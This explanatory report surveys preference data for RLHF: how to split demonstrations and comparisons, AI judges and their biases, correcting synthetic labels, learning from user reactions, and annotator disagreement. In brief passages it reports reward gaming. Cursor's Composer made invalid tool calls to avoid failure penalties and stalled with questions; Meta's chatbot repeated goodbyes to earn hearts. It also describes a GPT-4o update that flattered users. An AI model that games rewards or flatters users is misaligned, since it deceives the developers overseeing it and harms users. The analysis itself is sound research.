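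The exact split often made little difference. For most tasks, the splits that scored within 10% of the best covered 55% to 75% of the possible range. This range was generally wider for larger models, partly because a higher best score makes a 10% tolerance larger in absolute terms. A 10% tolerance is generous, however. If a model trained with the best split solves 80% of a set of mathematics problems, a split that produces a model solving 72% still counts as near-optimal.

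Demonstrations usually cost more than comparisons, so the researchers repeated their analysis with demonstrations costing one, two, five and ten times as much. The range of good splits generally widened as demonstrations became more expensive, but the researchers left out the option of buying no demonstrations because it consistently did worse.

Wang, Verma and colleagues recommend testing the five splits on the smallest model in a family, finding those within 5% or 10% of the best, and using the middle of that range for the larger model. In their experiments, the chosen split was within 5% of the best on the larger model in 94.3% of cases and within 10% in 97.1%. This saves a lot of computing, but not necessarily any human work. A developer with a budget of 10,000 samples needs 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons to test both extremes, which is twice the budget. The procedure makes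 most sense for a developer who already has similar data from an earlier project, although every test trained and evaluated on the same task.

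## Can AI judges replace paid annotators?

AI models now make many of the comparisons that annotators used to make, mainly because they are cheaper. Lambert puts the price of one piece of human preference data in 2026 at around $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while a judgment from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. Comparisons judged by an AI model, usually of outputs also written by AI, are called synthetic preference data. They are usually the better choice for a developer with a small budget, but people still have to tell the judge what to look for and find out where it goes wrong.

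### How an AI judge labels a pair

An AI judge is usually an ordinary language model given a prompt that describes the task, sometimes includes a few worked examples, and then presents a request and two numbered responses. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) used the probabilities the model assigned to answering "1" and "2" instead of asking for a written verdict. This produces a graded label, such as 60% to 40%, which they trained the reward model to match.

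The order of the responses can sway an AI judge, so Lee and colleagues had it judge each pair in both orders and averaged the results. If the judge gives a response an 80% chance of being the better one when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the label is 60%. Having the judge explain its reasoning before choosing also brought its choices closer to people's.

Banerjee and colleagues took 32 votes from an AI judge on each pair, randomising the order within the pair, and kept the majority choice. On average, 92% of the votes on helpfulness and 88% of those on summaries matched the majority. This shows only that the judge is consistent. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, list three known biases of AI judges, which tend to favour longer answers, answers shown first, and answers from models like themselves. Random ordering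 deals with the second, but a judge biased towards long answers can still pick the longer one in all 32 votes.

### Constitutional AI and the first comparisons

The earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data in RLHF was constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022 and still uses for its Claude models. People write a constitution, a list of principles covering, for example, whether an answer is truthful or encourages violence. Lambert describes two stages. First, a model answers a prompt, then repeatedly criticises its answer against a principle and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model to imitate the final versions. Then an AI model is given two responses and a randomly chosen principle, and picks the better response. The developer trains a reward model on these choices, just as with human ones.

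Anthropic's reward model learned from a mixture of human and AI preferences, so the project did not show whether AI labels could replace human labels entirely. Lee and colleagues tested this by having a large version of Google's PaLM 2 model label pairs of responses that annotators had already judged. They trained one reward model on the AI labels and another on the human labels, used each to train a small PaLM 2 model, and had people evaluate the results.

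| People's verdict | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summary preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful reply preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Reply rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

Lee and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between models trained on AI labels and models trained on human labels, in either summarisation or helpful dialogue. Combining the two kinds of label did not improve on human labels alone. They estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

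A judge no larger than the model it was training could still improve that model. When a small PaLM 2 model supplied the labels for summarisation, people preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time. In another version, the same judge scored each response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, with no reward model in between, and the figure was 74%. This version avoids the problem, described earlier, of the reward model becoming outdated as the policy changes, but it still passes on the judge's biases.

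Both reward models were trained on the same pairs, so this is a fairly clean comparison of human and AI labels. But both used the same number of labels, so it doesn't test the main attraction of AI labels, which is that a developer can afford many more of them.

### What the same money buys

Banerjee and colleagues budgeted the same amount of money for human and synthetic data. They bought human data at an estimated $1.30 per sample and generated synthetic data for two tasks, helpful conversation and summarising forum posts. Using a randomly chosen persona, a model with 8 billion parameters wrote a request or a post, then two candidate responses. A 32-billion-parameter judge voted on the responses.

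This produced over 100,000 pairs for each task. The total cost was $1,068 for helpfulness and $2,124 for summarisation, or about 1 cent and 2 cents per pair. Judging accounted for more than 98% of each total. With one vote per pair instead of 32, the data would have cost less than a twentieth as much. At 32 votes per pair, $100 buys about 9,800 synthetic pairs for helpfulness, compared with 76 human ones.

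The researchers trained three open base models, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, by imitation and then DPO, as described earlier. They tested budgets from $100 to $1,000 for both kinds of data, and a further budget of $13,000 for human data alone, enough for 10,000 samples. For 2,048 test prompts, a different AI judge compared each trained model's responses with reference responses.

On helpfulness, the first few hundred dollars of synthetic data brought most of the benefit. Win rates for Llama and Qwen then levelled off, while Olmo's fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at $1,000, as more of its responses broke off mid-sentence. The best human dataset, NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, barely changed the models at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, it beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo.

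On summarisation, the first $100 spent on synthetic data brought most of its benefit, and human data never did as well. Llama's best win rate was 72% with synthetic data and 59% with $13,000 of human data.

The early plateau suggests that the quality of the synthetic data limited the results more than the amount did. Every pair came from the same small generator and the same judge, so later pairs probably repeated much of the information in earlier ones. A stronger generator might improve the results, but Banerjee and colleagues leave that to future work.

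Mixing human and synthetic data did worse on average than using the better source alone in almost every case. The researchers split $13,000 between the two, spending 95% to 99% on human data. For helpfulness, spending 95% on human data bought 9,500 human samples, and the remaining 5% bought about 64,000 of the much cheaper synthetic ones. Llama's summarisation win rate was between 52% and 56% with every mixture, lower than with either source alone.

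### How far the result can be trusted

Of the uncertainties here, the price of human data matters least. Banerjee and colleagues repeated the analysis with prices from $1.00 to $1.60 per comparison and saw the same pattern. For 10,000 human comparisons to cost $400, each would have to cost 4 cents. The true price is probably higher than $1.30, which would widen the gap.

The evaluation is a bigger concern, because an AI judge decided which models won. To check the judge, two of the researchers judged 50 comparisons per task themselves. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80% of the time and with the judge 72% and 76% of the time. On summaries, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and with the judge 78% and 66% of the time. The judge therefore did about as well as a third person would have. But with 50 comparisons, each percentage could easily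 be off by 12 points, and two researchers who know the project are a poor sample of users.

The judge's instructions may also have favoured synthetic data on summarisation. The judge had to prefer a shorter, well-formatted summary to one that was longer than the post, repeated itself or exposed the model's reasoning, even if the shorter one covered less. Models trained on synthetic data wrote summaries averaging 92 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), while those trained on human data averaged 213. Some of the lead could therefore come from avoiding these faults rather than from picking out the important points. Lee and colleagues, who had people choose between the summaries, found a tie.

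Most importantly, the experiment compared whole datasets, not just labels. Models trained on the human summarisation data imitated summaries from 2020, while the synthetic summaries came from a much newer model. Part of the difference may be that the newer text was better to imitate, whoever had judged it. The helpfulness results also suggest this, since HelpSteer3, from 2025, beat Anthropic's 2022 dataset even though the test prompts came from Anthropic's. A developer who paid people to compare a current model's responses might get more for the money than these curves suggest.

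*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, avoids this problem because it labels comments that already exist. It reports that classifiers trained on 3,800 labels from a GPT model did as well as those trained on 3,800 human labels, or slightly better. Classifiers trained on about 6.5 times as many AI labels, at a tenth of the cost of the human ones, beat the human-trained version on three of four base models. This result may not hold for preferences between two answers, because they usually lack a written definition like the one for hate speech.

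### Errors that more labels cannot fix

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are "high-noise and low-bias" while synthetic data are "low-noise and high-bias". Human annotators err in different directions, so many of their mistakes cancel out in a large dataset. An AI judge that prefers long answers makes the same mistake each time, so a model trained on more of its labels learns that preference more thoroughly.

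This may be one reason why simple mixing disappoints. Xia and colleagues point out that adding a few human labels to a large pile of AI labels does not generally remove the bias. They use the human labels to measure it instead. The judge also labels the pairs that people have judged, and training then minimises

loss on the AI-labelled pairs − (loss with AI labels − loss with human labels, on the pairs people judged).

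Suppose the judge picks the longer response 70% of the time, and people pick it 55% of the time on the same pairs. The term in brackets measures this 15-point excess, and subtracting it corrects the judge's results on the far larger set of pairs that nobody has checked. An extra weighting adjusts for the two sets of responses coming from different models.

The researchers tested this with judges they had deliberately biased. With trusted labels for 20% of the data, the correction raised the win rate on summaries from 71.8% to 74.6%, compared with 81.6% when all the labels were trusted. In dialogue it raised the win rate from 57.0% to 59.7%, compared with 64.5%. The method therefore recovered roughly a third of the loss. In both tasks, however, the trusted labels came from another AI model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and the experiment involved no new human judgments. It therefore showed that one model's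 labels can be corrected towards another's.

If people have judged only a few pairs, the correction is itself noisy. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, show that adding more AI labels cannot reduce this noise below a certain level, which depends on the number of human labels. They therefore apply only part of the correction. In theory, the best weight is

B² / (B² + S/n),

where B is the size of the judge's bias, S is the noise that remains in each human label's contribution, and n is the number of human labels in each training step. If B² is 1 and S is 100, the correction gets half its full weight with 100 human labels and 90% with 900. With an unbiased judge, the weight falls to zero and the AI labels do nearly all the work. In practice nobody knows B in advance, so the method estimates it during training.

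### Sending only the doubtful pairs to people

Another approach is to let a model label everything and have people check the labels most likely to be wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, find those labels in several steps:

1. GPT-4o labels all the pairs, and the researchers train a reward model on its labels.
2. They rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's choice. Correct labels tend to be near the top, since they fit the general pattern.
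3. At the very bottom, where the reward model strongly disagrees, they simply reverse the label. People judge the doubtful pairs just above.
4. They train a new reward model on the human labels, repeated several times to give them more influence, and on the AI labels that seem reliable. Then they rank the pairs again.

Xu and colleagues ran this on a quarter of each dataset and used the final reward model to label the rest. On Anthropic's dialogue data, accuracy rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%, with people labelling 6% of the pairs. On Reddit summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%, with people labelling 7%. They then trained language models on the resulting labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the trained models with the original ones.

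| Labels used for training | Win rate, dialogue | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, plus human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| AI, plus human labels for doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

For 100,000 pairs at $1.30 each, having people label only 6% would cut the cost of human work from $130,000 to $7,800. Real savings would probably be smaller. The human labels in this experiment came from existing datasets, so nobody measured how long people take to label the doubtful pairs or how often they disagree about them. Judgments are least reliable on close pairs, as the Llama 2 data showed. The accuracy figures also look high next to the 63% agreement Anthropic reported for its own helpfulness data, so the labels in this test may have been cleaner than those a developer would get from a vendor.

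In *ACT as Human*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) had one model label each item and another estimate the probability that the label was wrong, then had people review the items most likely to be wrong. They report that this saved up to 90% of the human work, and that on most datasets the final models performed within 2% of models trained on fully human-labelled data. The model best at finding errors was usually not the one that had done the labelling. The tasks were classifying images and text and answering questions about medical images, where a reviewer can see that a label is wrong, and mistakes are harder to find in preferences.

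Afzali and colleagues, whose small labelling model featured earlier, leave people out of this step. They give each of that model's labels a weight of

2 × (sigmoid(score gap) − 0.5).

A gap of 3 gets a weight of 0.91 and a gap of 0.2 gets 0.10, so doubtful pairs hardly count. This method is cheaper than asking people, but it largely ignores the cases that are difficult for the judge. According to Xu and colleagues, those cases often matter most when a customer wants a model adapted to a special purpose.

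### Criteria written by experts

Replacing annotators with a judge moves some of the human work from comparing responses to describing a good one. A constitution describes good responses for all prompts, while a rubric is a checklist for a single prompt that a judge can apply item by item. Lambert's example is a museum curator who asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. The rubric has hard rules, such as requiring exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, and looser principles, such as engaging language. Another format gives up to 5 marks for each essential point and takes off 1 or 2 for common mistakes, and the total can serve as the reward.

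If a judge uses the $270 rubric from the earlier example to grade 500 responses, the expert's pay comes to 54 cents per response. A rubric also stays useful as the policy improves, while comparisons become outdated.

Models can also write rubrics, but the rubrics are not always good. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that rubrics written by a model that saw only the prompt could make a judge less accurate than it was with no rubric, while a more elaborate procedure improved accuracy. According to *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), automatic methods often still need human material, such as a reference answer or existing preference data. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a system searched for rubrics that separate expert writing from a model's. The results depended on the quality of the human examples and on the judge, and weak judges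 could not tell the two kinds of writing apart.

### Where judges need checking

How well an AI judge agrees with people depends heavily on the task. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), a judge and a human annotator agreed on 98.8% of 720 responses when classifying whether each favoured a privileged group, a marginalised group or neither. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), which compared the quality of arguments, the judge agreed with the majority of human participants 72% of the time. The participants often disagreed with each other too, and in 84% of the comparisons the judge was at least as close to the rest of the group as an individual participant was. Without this comparison to individual participants, a developer can't tell whether 72% agreement reflects a poor judge or a question on which people differ.

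AI judges also fail on tasks that have right answers. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared AI and expert marking of real students' mathematics. The AI judges gave too many marks to work that looked plausible or reached the correct result, and sometimes to work whose main error they had identified. Training a model against such a judge would reward convincing but wrong arguments. For images, *MM-RLHF* (2025) kept human annotators because the models of the time missed small visual differences, though newer models may miss fewer.

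Combining people and models can work better than either alone. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports the highest agreement when people guided an AI labeller and gave it relevant examples. People working without AI help did worse, especially on objective tasks, where a model with tools is good at checking facts.

Lambert recommends that newcomers try AI feedback first and expects larger projects to add human data later. He notes that companies still regard their human data as a major technical advantage, although no published study explains exactly what it gives them.

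### Whose preferences does a judge reproduce?

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) reports that AI judges given no instructions about whose view to take tend to agree more with White, college-educated annotators than with others. Telling a judge to answer as a member of a particular group made little difference on average, because it increased agreement with some groups and reduced it with others. Agreement with minority groups was especially likely to fall. Developers therefore can't assume that prompting a judge to answer as a member of a group will replace hiring annotators from that group.

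Using several different AI judges may not help much either. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models' and people's views on what counts as reasonable in legal questions. Differences on single questions were mostly small, but over the whole set the models' views were consistently closer to those of some demographic groups than others, and this pattern was broadly similar across model families.

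Writing the instructions also means choosing whose preferences count. A company's staff usually write the constitution or the judging prompt, although Anthropic has experimented with principles written by outside groups. Banerjee and colleagues told their helpfulness evaluator to give the ranking that most people would give. Even a perfect judge of that kind would lose information if it were used to label training data. If 60% of people prefer response A, 100 annotators produce about 60 votes for A and 40 for B, so a reward model trained on those votes learns that the choice is close. The judge picks A every time, so the reward model learns that everyone agrees. Graded labels like those of Lee and colleagues could preserve the split, but only if the judge's 60% reflects the share of people who prefer A rather than the judge's own confidence.

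## Can users' everyday reactions replace paid annotation?

Developers can train a chatbot or coding assistant on its users' everyday reactions without hiring annotators. This works best when the reaction is close to the product's goal, as when a programmer accepts or ignores a suggested line of code. For general chatbots, published results favour keeping annotators' judgments and making users' reactions a smaller part of the reward.

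### What a product can record

Some signals are explicit, meaning the user deliberately gives an opinion. Others are implicit, and the developer has to infer an opinion from what the user did.

| Signal | Effort for the user | How common | What it may reflect besides quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down, or a heart | One tap | Rare; about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot get a heart | A warm tone, agreement, the end of a pleasant chat |
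| Choice between two answers | Reading a second answer | Only when the product asks | Careless clicking, length, layout |
| Retry, rephrasing or complaint | Typing another message | Common in longer conversations | A vague first request, a personal taste |
| Accepting suggested code | One keystroke | Very common | How easy the next edit was to predict |
| Keeping or changing an edit | None | Every edit | Whether the user checked the code |
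| Continued use | None | Every user, after a delay | Habit, or trouble getting an answer |

The developer still has to pay to collect and interpret these signals. Offering two answers means generating both, and finding complaints in conversations takes another model, which may miss most of them. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled the user messages in 109 conversations by hand. The user's second message contained feedback on the first answer in 30 of the 34 conversations from WildChat, a collection of everyday conversations with GPT models. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback in all 109 conversations, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

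Implicit signals are easy to misread. Participants in *MonitrLLM* (2026) reported that 30% of their conversations with follow-up prompts had failed, compared with 12% of those with a single prompt, so a long conversation may be a sign of failure rather than interest. People's stated preferences may also differ from their behavior, as they often did in PRISM-X.

Everyday reactions are attractive because their supply grows with the product's use. They are on-policy, meaning they respond to the current model's outputs, and collecting them doesn't require a new annotation contract. They also come from the people the model will serve, who can often find out whether the answer worked. Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses such reactions extensively to train Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by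 Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next training step takes one and a half to two hours.

### Estimating who chooses carefully

A company can test paid annotators on pairs for which it already knows the better answer. It can't do this with users, who write their own questions and have no duty to choose carefully. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest showing each user one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Careful users should pick the stronger model's answer more often, while people who click at random will pick each model about half the time. In the formula

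P(user picks the stronger model) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2),

μ is how often the stronger model would win if everyone chose carefully, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 74% of the time, and a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 picks it about 55% of the time.

A developer can't separate users' attentiveness from μ using their choices alone. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive if μ is 0.6, or mostly careless if μ is 1. Cai and Li therefore propose having experts label a few dozen pairs to estimate μ. An algorithm then alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness and updating its estimate of how attentiveness varies across users. The developer drops the least attentive users and trains on everyone else's choices.

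Cai and Li tested training on users' choices by simulating 400 users, who each chose between two answers 50 times. A reward model made the careful choices, and the careless ones were random. After DPO on all the choices, a Qwen model beat its starting version 58% to 67% of the time, depending on the prompts and the mix of users. Keeping only the most attentive 80% of users raised the win rate by 1 to 6 percentage points. When both answers came from the same model, filtering made no difference because careful and careless users looked alike.

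Attentive users are also hard to tell from inattentive ones when the models differ only slightly. If μ were 0.6, fully attentive users would pick the stronger model 60% of the time, and users with an attentiveness of 0.2 would pick it 52% of the time. With 50 choices per user, chance alone typically moves each user's percentage by about 7 points.

A more basic problem is that the main version of the method assumes the same μ for everyone. A careful user who likes the weaker model's shorter answers looks careless, so the filter could remove people with minority tastes. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users first, but their study had no real users, so nobody knows how many such people the filter would drop.

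### Learning from what users write next

A follow-up message can explain what was wrong, which a thumbs-down cannot. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use this by running the same model twice over an answer, once with the original conversation and once with the user's next message added as a hint. Each token of the answer gets the value

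log P(token, given the conversation and the next message) − log P(token, given the conversation).

Suppose a user asks for only "yes" or "no", gets a full sentence and complains. If the hint cuts the probability of an unwanted word from 60% to 15%, that word gets a value of −1.39, and training makes it less likely. The method needs no annotator or reward model.

The researchers trained four open models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and the model also improved on the other benchmarks. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on hard prompts, mainly mathematics and coding. The training conversations were old ones with other models, so the experiment did not test the method in a live product.

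Liu and colleagues had less success. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to replace ones that had drawn complaints, with or without seeing the complaint, then trained two smaller models on the new answers. Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint led to better scores in three of four comparisons on a benchmark of short questions, but worse scores in all four on a benchmark of longer, more complex requests. One explanation they offer is that the complex requests were already clear, and the models had learned to guess at unspoken wishes when they should have followed the instructions closely.

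Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the evaluation misses the benefit of user feedback. They had models revise answers with and without the user's complaint, and an AI judge decided whether each revision fixed the problem. On real conversations, the larger model succeeded 89% of the time with the complaint and 70% without it. But in cases where only the revision written with the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that revision 34% of the time when it compared the two directly.

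The judge's verdicts on real conversations agreed only weakly with a person's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The evidence is firmer for errors that the researchers planted, where kappa was 0.81. On those errors, the complaint raised the larger model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and a smaller model's from 42.7% to 77.9%.

Many complaints should not influence a shared model, because training on them would impose one user's wishes on other people. For example, a user might ask for a pasta recipe and then mention that it should be vegan. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort real complaints, it classified only 48% as applicable to everyone asking the same question.

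### Products trained on live reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training a version of Meta's chatbot on heart reactions. The researchers first trained a reward model to predict whether a response would get a heart, using a million examples, 100,000 of them with hearts. Users heart about 0.1% of messages, so collecting 100,000 hearts takes about 100 million messages. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users, so it could also help predict how people would react to a new version before release.

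Meta kept its annotators, and its training combined the heart model with reward models for helpfulness and safety, which had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The heart model had a weight of 0.1 in one version and 0.3 in another. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose from about 1,000 per million messages to 1,097 with the lower weight and 1,280 with the higher.

The gain came with a drop in helpfulness scores of 4% in the first version and 16% in the second. People often leave a heart when they say goodbye, and in the second version the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Sometimes the chatbot repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was still writing. Both versions became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Han and colleagues preferred the version with the smaller weight.

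Other companies have trained on signals closer to what their customers want. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) used past clicks to train a model that suggests new wordings for ads. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor retrains its coding agent, Composer, on users' responses as often as every five hours.

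| Product | Signal | Scale | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's chatbot | Hearts | At least 1 million prompts per version | 9.7% or 28% more hearts |
| Facebook ad text | Clicks | 34,849 advertisers and 640,000 ad variations over 10 weeks | Click-through rate up 6.7% |
| Cursor Tab | Accepted suggestions | Over 400 million requests a day | 21% fewer suggestions, acceptance rate up 28% |
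| Cursor Composer | Edits and follow-up messages | Billions of tokens per training cycle | 2.28% more edits kept, 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups |

The advertising study is the strongest of these. Jiang and colleagues randomly assigned advertisers to the new model or an older one. They built the training comparisons from ads that differed only in their text, and thousands of people had seen each text, so one careless click had little effect. The researchers acknowledge that they used clicks as a substitute for purchases, which are too rare to train on easily.

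Tab's reward shows how a developer can turn a reaction into a rule about when to stay silent. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. With 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

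Composer found ways to raise its reward without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer had made an invalid request to a tool, such as a file reader. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it would probably fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward in both cases. Its researchers argue that such tricks are less likely to go unnoticed in a live product, because real users want to get something done. That is plausible for code that doesn't run, but users may be quite happy with flattery.

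### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April the company had noticed the problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

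OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked useful separately. OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy under control, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This early assessment did not measure the effect of each change, so the episode doesn't prove that the ratings alone were to blame. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

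Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went with the users' reactions, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial had measured thumbs ratings, choices between answers and usage. These overlapped with the training signal, so a bias towards flattery could make the model look better in both training and the trial.

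Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned to let volunteers try some models early. It still described user feedback as critical to its decisions.

### Who reacts, and why

Most users never rate an answer, and the ratings that others leave can misrepresent how many users are satisfied. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied, and 1% of the satisfied users leave a thumbs-up while 10% of the dissatisfied users leave a thumbs-down. Every 1,000 answers then produce 8 positive ratings and 20 negative ones, so only 29% of the ratings are positive. A system that satisfied only about 29% of its users could produce the same ratings if satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to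 leave one.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, group conversations by topic, estimate quality within each group, and weight the groups by their share of all conversations. This stops a topic that attracts many ratings from dominating the average. In simulations, the estimates were off by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 25 to 43 for the plain average. They were this accurate only when the researchers supplied rough information about how often users leave positive ratings and how much negative ratings outnumber positive ones. Without that information, their methods were off by 22 to 33 points.

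Weighting by topic doesn't add the views of people who never click or fix a reward model that has learned mostly from one kind of use. Meta's heart reactions tended to come from emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and the biggest increases after training were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Implicit signals reduce this problem, since every programmer who sees a Tab suggestion either accepts it or doesn't. *Feedback by Design* (2026) explores interfaces that prompt people for more detailed feedback, which may also help.

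Some users give feedback to manipulate the model. In conversations from Chatbot Arena, Liu and colleagues found people praising a model to encourage it to continue with harmful requests. Training on that praise would reward the model for complying. A filter for inattentive users might not catch these people, because they may choose their feedback carefully. Meta's heart model also gave low scores to some proper refusals, because people seldom leave a heart when the chatbot refuses a request. Han and colleagues tried filtering out such examples, saw little improvement, and relied on a separate safety reward model instead. Even so, both versions trained on hearts scored somewhat lower on safety.

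### Privacy and consent

Unlike paid annotators, who know they are producing training data, users may not know what happens to their clicks. Lambert notes that some applications train on users' choices while others use them only to compare models. WildChat openly offered people free access to GPT models in return for their conversation logs. Liu and colleagues still warn that training on conversations could leak private information, and ask others to use their method only for research.

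Asking for volunteers, as OpenAI planned for some early tests, gives people a clearer choice. It also makes selection bias harder to deal with, because people who volunteer to test a chatbot may want different things from those who don't. *Constraining Participation* (2024) objects more broadly that feedback buttons let people react to a company's outputs but give them no say in what the system is for. It argues that companies should discuss that purpose with the groups their systems affect.

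## What does one reward model learn when annotators disagree?

Two people who judge the same pair of responses usually agree about three times in four. Stiennon and colleagues found that their annotators agreed with each other on 72% of the summary comparisons in the training data. On the comparisons the researchers had judged most often, which were between summaries from a single supervised model, annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues measured 73% agreement between annotators and 74% between annotators and researchers, counting half an agreement when only one person called a tie. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports about 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers, which it describes as poor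 compared with the summarisation project and InstructGPT. Anthropic had largely let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant.

Disagreements with different causes can produce the same agreement rate. Two annotators would agree 73% of the time if every pair of responses split people 84 to 16, or if everyone agreed on 46% of the pairs and divided evenly on the rest. A few careless answers could explain the first pattern, but the second would mean that many prompts have no response that suits most people.

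### Slips, unclear questions, hard pairs and real differences

Some disagreement comes from mistakes, since people don't always give the same answer twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs twice, three days apart. They chose the same response again 73.9% of the time if they had first called it much better, and 58.6% if they had called it slightly better. Developers can't solve this by dismissing a few bad annotators, because *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that inconsistency varied gradually from person to person, with no separate careless group.

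Collecting more labels per comparison averages out random mistakes. If each annotator independently picks the better response 84% of the time, the majority of three picks it 93% of the time.

When annotators disagree because the instructions are unclear, extra labels only give a more exact mixture of their interpretations. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave one overall preference agreed 61.65% of the time. When the researchers asked about helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.00% and 66.53%. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed people short clips of a simulated vehicle that earned points for collecting coins and reaching a goal. People could judge a path by the points it earned during the clip or by how good its decisions were for the whole journey, and the two criteria could favor different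 paths. Training people to use one criterion changed their choices, as did rewording the question in some tests. In a follow-up experiment, however, training on one of the criteria did not carry over to a new task, perhaps because the training had tired people.

Annotators also disagree because some pairs are hard to judge. In the summarisation project, agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best annotators on the easiest. One post came from a bride who dreaded shopping for a dress without her mother. Four annotators chose a summary that gave the gist but wrongly claimed that she was unsure whether to try on dresses, while three chose an accurate summary that left out most of her worries. More votes would measure this split more precisely but wouldn't settle whether accuracy matters more than coverage. Discussion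 may help more, because the researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, though some may just have deferred to the others. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that annotators who went back and forth between the two responses at least twice were more likely to disagree, so this behaviour may be a sign of a hard pair.

Finally, people may want different things. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. After setting aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, they found that annotators preferred opposite responses on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of these pairs and noted the likely causes of disagreement, often more than one for a pair.

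| Likely cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several reasonable meanings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

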